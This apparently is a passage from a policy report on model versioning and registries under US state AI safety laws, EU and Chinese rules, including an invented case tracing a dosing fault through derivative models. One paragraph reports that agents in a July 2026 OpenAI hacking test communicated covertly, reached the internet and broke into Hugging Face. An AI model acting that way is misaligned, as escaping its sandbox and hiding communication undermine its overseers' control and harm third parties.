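The details for Illinois come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since frontier developers operate in all three states.

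All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

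The California and New York laws don't cover most makers of derivative models. They define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing on the model themselves. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore has no duties under these laws and need not record the parent model. The EU's one-third rule does cover companies that retrain a model heavily.

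### Four documents, and no box for the version

The laws produce four main kinds of document. The table is based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, and the amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026).

| Document | What it is about | What the law says it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (New York and Illinois) | The company | In New York: names, addresses, owners and contacts |
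| Safety framework | The company's methods for all its frontier models | How it sets risk thresholds, tests models, protects weights and handles incidents |
| Transparency report | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Incident report | An event | Date, why it qualifies, a short description and, in the state's form, whether it involved internal use |

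Only the transparency report covers a particular model, and its list of required contents omits the model's name and version. In practice, the report will name the model, because a report about an unnamed model would make no sense and developers may use their existing system cards as the report. But the list does not require the exact snapshot, a hash or the names of earlier versions. Illinois requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about a model. That would work much better if the file also contained a standard identifier.

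None of the laws defines "substantially modified". A large developer must instead explain in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The framework is public, so customers can read the rule and complain if the company breaks it. In New York, failing to follow the framework can also bring a civil penalty. By contrast, the American rule for medical devices lets manufacturers set the limits of a version without publishing them.

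However, two companies can still choose different rules and so treat the same change differently. Frontier developers below the $500 million threshold must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to publish a framework, so their customers may never see the rule. The frameworks are about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could reasonably decide that an update that made a chatbot flatter its users was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

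### Reporting an incident with an unreleased model

The incident forms have the same gap. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lists the four items in the table, and California's and Illinois's lists are nearly identical. A sensible company would name the model in its description, and the office can ask if it doesn't. But members of the public can also use the forms, and they often won't know the version.

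In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of their hacking skills found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Most were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). The state laws require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so this model would not have needed one. A form could record that the incident involved internal use, but there would be no public document to connect it to.

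The laws may not require developers to report such an incident. They cover loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm on a catastrophic scale. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July test was about hacking rather than deception, so this last category might apply, but a company's lawyers could dispute whether the agents' secret communication was deceptive.

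Large developers must also send the states a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries would be a good place for a confidential identifier. If OpenAI had given the research model a code in its June summary and used the same code in a July incident report, officials could have compared what the company expected with what happened.

A shared code would also help the states work together. Narayan suggests that the states exchange reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If three states each received a report of the same event, a common incident number would show that the reports were about one event. A common model identifier would show whether different events involved the same model version.

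### New York's portal

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs it. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company that has to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among those that do.

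The required information appears in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A company must supply:

- every name under which it does business
- its main address and any offices in New York
- its significant owners, meaning those with 5% or more of a private company or 50% or more of a public one
- three contacts who can answer officials' questions

DIGIT will publish a list of registered developers without their contact details. A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the company transfers ownership of a frontier model. The transfer condition is odd, because the statement does not have to identify the frontier models the company owns.

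This company register is useful because it lets an official who hears about a dangerous model find someone to call. The official still has to ask the company which versions it is running.

DIGIT could change this without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may also adopt rules for further reporting that promotes safety and transparency. DIGIT could ask each company to list its deployed versions with their release dates and to use the same names in incident reports. This would also help the state's new AI research center, at the public university in Binghamton, which will evaluate advanced systems independently and will need to identify the version each result applies to.

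The penalties are small for companies of this size. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day, and failing to report an incident can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. McKernon and colleagues point to the EU's data protection law, under which the most serious breaches can cost 4% of revenue, or $20 million for the same company. New York's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the state's law on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

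### A version number inside the picture

The American rule closest to a version identifier is in California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024. The act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure into the images, video and audio the systems create. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A 2025 amendment moved the starting date from January 2026 to August 2, 2026.

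China's hidden labels identify the provider and the item but do not have to include the version. A California label does include it, so someone who finds a fake video could report which version made it without asking the company. California's law does not cover text, so it would not help with a chatbot's medical advice. It also requires the version of the system, and a provider that keeps the number "2" for its product through several changes of weights could put "2" in every file.

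### A federal order about particular models

A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme to give the US government early access to frontier models. The order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute would bring a model into the scheme, according to Crowell & Moring. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that access could begin up to 30 days before release and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

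On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, so the government had to specify which models it meant, and registering the company would not have been enough to identify them.

Product names were probably sufficient because the two models were well known and the company complied. A less cooperative company could evade an order that relies on names by renaming the model, as it could with an EU withdrawal order. Amazon's and Google's services also use other names for Claude, which might leave those hosts unsure what to do. An order could avoid both problems by identifying the weights by hash and covering any version made from them.

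Identifiers would also help customers tell whether the version restored on July 1 was the one they had tested in early June. If it had the same weights with new filters, earlier test results on its general abilities should still hold, but results on its refusals might not.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, propose that a law should apply to a developer based on what the whole company does, such as spending more than a certain amount on AI research each year, rather than on whether one of its models passes a technical threshold.

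Their main evidence is OpenAI's release of o1 just after the veto of SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, on the assumption that the next dangerous models would be larger. But o1 became better at mathematics and programming by spending longer on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at these tasks, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

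Training computing is also hard to define. It is unclear whether the total should include work lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or computing that one model uses to write training examples for another. States could answer these questions differently, so the law might cover a model in one state but not in a neighbouring one. Companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have to inspect their training records to catch them.

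Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that many risks do not come from any one model. An AI product may combine several models with other software, and an employee might steal a company's research secrets or sabotage its safety systems. Rules that apply to the company can cover all of these risks.

The state laws are a compromise that uses the 10²⁶ threshold but adds a revenue test and puts most duties on the company. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this general approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

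Ball and Ramakrishnan make a strong case against using training compute to decide who must comply, but their argument is much weaker against identifying versions. A law could apply to companies that spend heavily on AI and require them to number every version they release. Nobody would have to measure training compute, and o1-mini would get a number along with o1. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for this, since they accept that some requirements may concern the properties of models.

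Even with rules for companies, officials still need to know which version was running when something went wrong. If a version leaks private data, they can use a company register to reach the developer. But to warn a hospital, they have to say which version is affected, or the hospital may switch off a safe model and keep the faulty one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California still has to make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. Adding the version to the incident report form would be an easy way to start.

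Some of the paper's points make version identifiers harder to design. Since o1 performs better when it runs longer before answering, the same weights can be safe at one setting and risky at another, so an incident report needs to include the setting as well as the version. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider models that keep learning after release. Such a model would have no fixed set of weights, and its developer would have to save and number copies at regular intervals.

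### Cost, secrecy and the road to licensing

McKernon and colleagues accept that a registry could slow developers down if they had to submit too much information too often. The amount of work depends mostly on what a company must submit for each version. Submitting a name, a date and a line about the change would take very little work, even for a company that updates its chatbot every month or two, and far less than the yearly audits that Illinois will require. The registry would also be tiny compared with Hugging Face or the FDA's device database, with about 200 frontier models by 2030.

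Concerns about secrecy apply more to some parts of a registry than to others. McKernon and colleagues warn that thieves or saboteurs could use the locations of data centres and the names of people with access to the weights. Criminals might learn from test results how to misuse a model. A list of released versions with their dates contains none of this information. Unreleased models are more sensitive, because competitors can learn what a company is working on even from a model's name, so their identifiers should stay in the confidential part of the registry.

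The three states exempt all incident reports from their public records laws. They will publish yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These will contain only anonymous, combined information, so a hospital will not be able to tell from them whether the version it uses was involved in an incident. The states could keep the reports confidential and still publish a short notice when a released version has a fault that its users need to know about.

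The fear that registration will turn into licensing is harder to dismiss. McKernon and colleagues say their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list measures that governments could later build on it, including licences, compulsory off switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. Their enforcement plan adds to the worry, because if buyers may use only registered models, an official who delays a registration can keep a model off the market. China's regulators already withhold filing numbers until companies fix their models.

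Recent events in the United States give the critics more reason for concern. The June order disclaimed licensing, but within weeks the government had forced two models off the market. In New York, supporters of a second RAISE Act want audits by state-licensed firms and possibly limits on computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026). But none of this required a model registry. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the two models off the market.

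A legislature could still reduce the risk by making registration automatic. The developer would submit the form and receive an identifier at once, as a publisher does when it takes the next ISBN from its block. Officials could later fine the company for false information, but they could not refuse to issue the identifier. If lawmakers wanted officials to have the power to stop a release, they would have to pass a separate law and defend it in public.

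## One model family under each set of rules

Even if developers could register models automatically, somebody would have to decide which changes to a model need a new identifier. The existing rules give different answers. To compare them, take an invented open model, Heron 1, which has 100 billion weights and took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its developer published the weights on March 2 under the name heron-1 and also runs the model in a chatbot. Eight changes follow:

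1. The developer edits the chatbot's system prompt to keep answers short, and some answers lose their safety warnings.
2. On May 10, the developer trains the model further and publishes the new weights under the same name.
3. A hobbyist publishes a 4-bit copy of the March weights, which makes slightly more mistakes about doses.
4. A hospital supplier fine-tunes heron-1 on 200 million tokens of discharge letters, using 0.002% of the original computing, and sells the result as WardNote.
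5. The developer adds a filter that blocks some questions about overdoses.
6. The developer starts sending simple questions to a smaller, less accurate model, Heron Mini.
7. A fault in the serving software makes some answers worse.
8. Another company averages the weights of WardNote and DoseHelper, a fine-tune for pharmacists, and publishes the result as WardDose.

The table shows which changes need a new identifier, assuming that the weights count as the text of a book and that every product is medical software that the Chinese public can use. For the EU guidelines, "yes" would mean a new legal model or a new provider.

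| Change | Hash of the weights | ISBN rule | EU device rule | EU guidelines | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | No | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Further training, same name | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4-bit copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for each company that hosts it |
| Supplier's fine-tune | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| New safety filter | No | Only if the unfiltered version stays on sale | Yes | No | Probably not |
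| Routing to a smaller model | No | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Serving fault | No | No | No | No | No |
| Merge of two derivatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

The ISBN column is generous, because the agency would refuse to number a chatbot that changes this often.

### Where the rules disagree

The rules differ most clearly when a developer trains a model further and keeps the same name. The model's hash changes, a publisher would call the result a new edition, and a device maker would need a new device identifier if the model performed differently. Under the EU guidelines, it is still the same model no matter how much training the developer adds.

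China requires a new test after an important update, but not a new filing number. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, directs providers to set up a process for repeating their safety assessments after "important" model updates, but does not define "important". At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, and the suggested test has at least 2,000 questions. Heron's developer could therefore have two sets of test results, for the March and May weights, under one filing number. It would probably also have to report the update because, according to AppInChina, the filing documents describe the model's version.

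Only the device rule clearly covers the edited system prompt, and only because some answers lost their warnings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on January 22, 2026, the company changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. A change of tone might count as a minor revision under the device rule, but confirming that would require testing whether the answers also became less accurate. In book publishing, BIC notes that correcting a single dosage in a medical textbook can be significant enough for a new ISBN. By that reasoning, a one-line instruction that removes safety warnings also warrants a new identifier.

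The device rule can also require too many identifiers. Under the Medical Devices Coordination Group's *MDCG 2018-5* (2018), a product needs a new device identifier when its name or interface language changes. If the supplier sold WardNote in English, Polish and Greek, one fault in the weights would affect products with three device identifiers. Investigators would need a separate identifier for the weights to see that the products share them.

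The ISBN rule would sensibly give the 4-bit copy a new identifier, but the comparison with books is imperfect. A PDF and an EPUB need different ISBNs even though they contain the same words, whereas rounding a model's weights can change its answers. Users could tell from a new identifier that they have a different file, but not whether tests of the original still apply.

If Heron's developer sells the service both with and without the new filter, it could number the two versions separately, as publishers do with e-books that have different usage restrictions. AppInChina advises that materially changing a model's safety layer makes a full filing more likely in China. This matters most to companies that have only registered an application built on somebody else's model, because Heron's developer would already have made a full filing.

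Providers change existing models this way. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* that text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks it as AI-generated. All three models kept their names.

Routing creates a different problem because the chatbot's name identifies neither Heron 1 nor Heron Mini, even if each model has a correct identifier. In March 2026, OpenAI began switching paying users to GPT-5.4 mini when they reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though users could not select the smaller model from the menu. That month it also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT and continued existing conversations on newer models. One saved conversation can therefore contain answers from two versions, and only a version label on each answer would show which model produced it.

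None of the rules requires a new identifier for a serving fault, and it would be hard to require one, because a company cannot label a fault it has not noticed. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on problems at its "Extended" setting. It restored the old level on February 4. Investigating such a case requires a dated log of settings and software. Under the device rule, the repair would at least get a new production identifier, so a hospital could tell which answers were given before the repair and which after.

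The EU rules are unclear on the merge because both parents come from Heron 1, and the Commission could count Heron's training compute once or twice. WardDose's total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it is counted once and 1.2 × 10²⁵ if it is counted twice. Only the second total is above the threshold for the strictest duties. Counting shared training once seems more sensible.

### Numbering the parts instead of the combinations

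A scheme that gave every configuration its own identifier would soon become unmanageable. Suppose Heron's developer releases 12 snapshots in a year, offers each at four levels of precision and uses three system prompts:

12 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations

If each snapshot, precision and prompt has its own identifier instead, the registry needs far fewer entries:

12 + 4 + 3 = 19 entries

A company that runs Heron then lists the parts it uses, such as snapshot heron-1-0510, precision 4bit-2 and prompt 03. A fourth system prompt would create 48 more combinations but need only one more entry. The European Union already has a similar system for numbering medical device components that are sold separately.

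The figure of 19 depends on being able to reproduce the quantised copies, so each precision's entry has to name the conversion program and its settings. If nobody can repeat the conversion, each snapshot at each precision needs its own hash. That makes 51 entries, for 48 files and three prompts, which is still about a third of 144.

A prompt that works well with one snapshot may cause trouble with another, so testing the parts separately is not enough. A laboratory should list every part it used, because its result applies only to that combination. For a short label, it can compute a hash of the list without registering all 144 combinations in advance.

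### A year of changes at OpenAI

Twelve snapshots a year is a modest assumption. The table shows the number of changes in OpenAI's developer changelog from December 4, 2025 to November 24, 2026. It excludes new names ending in "-latest" because they are aliases.

| Announced change | Number |
|---|---|
| New model name | 45 |
| New name for an existing model with added healthcare software | 4 |
| Existing name moved to another version | 12 |
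| Fault repaired under an unchanged name | 3 |

That is 64 changes in just under a year. OpenAI introduced a new model name about every eight days and moved the alias chat-latest five times. Anthropic's recent pace was similar, with five new models between September 22 and November 9, 2026.

Giving each part its own identifier would help in cases like the four healthcare names. The clinical software would need one new entry, which a hospital could list next to the model. If the software had a fault, the hospital would not have to work out which of the four names it affected.

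The count of 45 is probably too low. It leaves out the snapshot sora-2-2025-12-08, which the changelog mentions only in a note about moving the name sora-2. The changelog also omits ChatGPT's new system prompt of January 22. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. A registry should keep an entry even for a version withdrawn that quickly, since someone may later complain about one of its answers.

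Registering 64 changes a year would be easy if each entry were as short as those OpenAI already writes in its changelog. Reviewing every version before release would be harder. AppInChina says a full Chinese filing can take several months. If each of the 45 new models had taken three months to approve, about 11 would have been waiting at any time.

A registry also needs a way to group versions, so that a warning can cover a whole family. In October 2026 Anthropic added a field to its API that groups models by product line. For example, it returns "opus" for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A shared product line does not necessarily show that one model was made from another.

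### Tracing a wrong dose

On August 3, a doctor at an invented hospital uses WardNote to draft a discharge letter. The draft tells the patient to take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, every day instead of once a week. That mistake can be fatal, but a pharmacist notices it in time. To find out who else is at risk, investigators have to trace the fault back to Heron and then to Heron's other derivatives.

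| Step | Record needed | Who holds it | Where the chain breaks today |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the letter to the version of WardNote | Version, settings and time, saved with the letter | The hospital and the supplier | The hospital's software may save only the text |
| From WardNote to the version of Heron | The parent's commit identifier or hash | The supplier | The supplier may have recorded only "heron-1" |
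| From Heron to the cause | Old and new weights, for comparison | The developer or the site that hosts the files | The developer may have deleted the old weights |
| From Heron to its other derivatives | A list of models made from that version | The site that hosts the files | The list includes only declared derivatives, and usually names the parent without its version |
| From the derivatives to their users | Customer lists and contact details | Each derivative's maker | The maker often does not know who downloaded the model |

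Suppose the hospital and the supplier kept good records. They show that the supplier downloaded heron-1 on May 20, after the developer had replaced the weights. Investigators ask three models the same 200 questions about drugs that patients take once a week:

| Model | Wrong answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Heron 1, March weights | 1 |
| Heron 1, May weights | 24 |
| WardNote | 26 |

The fault evidently came from the developer's further training in May, and WardNote inherited it. If the supplier had recorded only the name heron-1, the investigators might have tested the March weights, found one mistake and blamed the supplier's fine-tuning. Users of the other derivatives would then have received no warning.

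The investigators next look for those derivatives. Suppose Hugging Face lists 60 other models that declare heron-1 as their parent. Their makers finished 35, including the 4-bit copy, before May 10, so these cannot contain the faulty weights. The other 25 could come from either version, because someone may have downloaded the March weights and fine-tuned them in June. Testing all 25 takes 5,000 questions, which a program can send and largely mark. The investigators find the fault in DoseHelper and eight others.

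The investigators do not find it in WardDose, because the model's maker never declared a parent and the model is not on the list. If the maker had named WardNote as the parent, they could have followed the chain another generation. They could still find WardDose by comparing its weights with Heron's, but only if someone suspected it or ran the comparison on every model on the site.

Even then, the investigators cannot warn everyone. DoseHelper's maker can email its paying customers, but a pharmacy that downloaded the file anonymously will learn of the fault only if it looks for news or its software checks for warnings. Scientists often miss retraction notices for much the same reason.

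The EU's rules for general-purpose models would do little to start this investigation. The supplier's fine-tune is far too small to make the company a provider, and Heron is below the computing threshold above which providers must normally report serious incidents. The Act's documentation duties mainly send information downstream. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a model's provider informs the companies that build on it about the model's capabilities and limitations. The hospital's discovery has to travel upstream from the supplier to Heron's developer, then downstream to the makers of the other derivatives. WardNote's device identifier would help the hospital reach the supplier but would not lead to Heron.

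In China, the result would depend on who used WardNote. If only hospital staff used it, it would probably need no filing number. If patients used it directly, the national standard would recommend that the service prominently disclose its foundation model. The investigators could then learn from the website that WardNote came from Heron, without asking the supplier, but they still might not know whether it used the March or May weights.

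Peking University's registration form for campus AI projects is the closest existing example of the missing record. It records each project's base model, whether the project is for medical use, where it runs and roughly how many people use it. If Heron turned out to be faulty, the university could first warn the medical projects with the most users.
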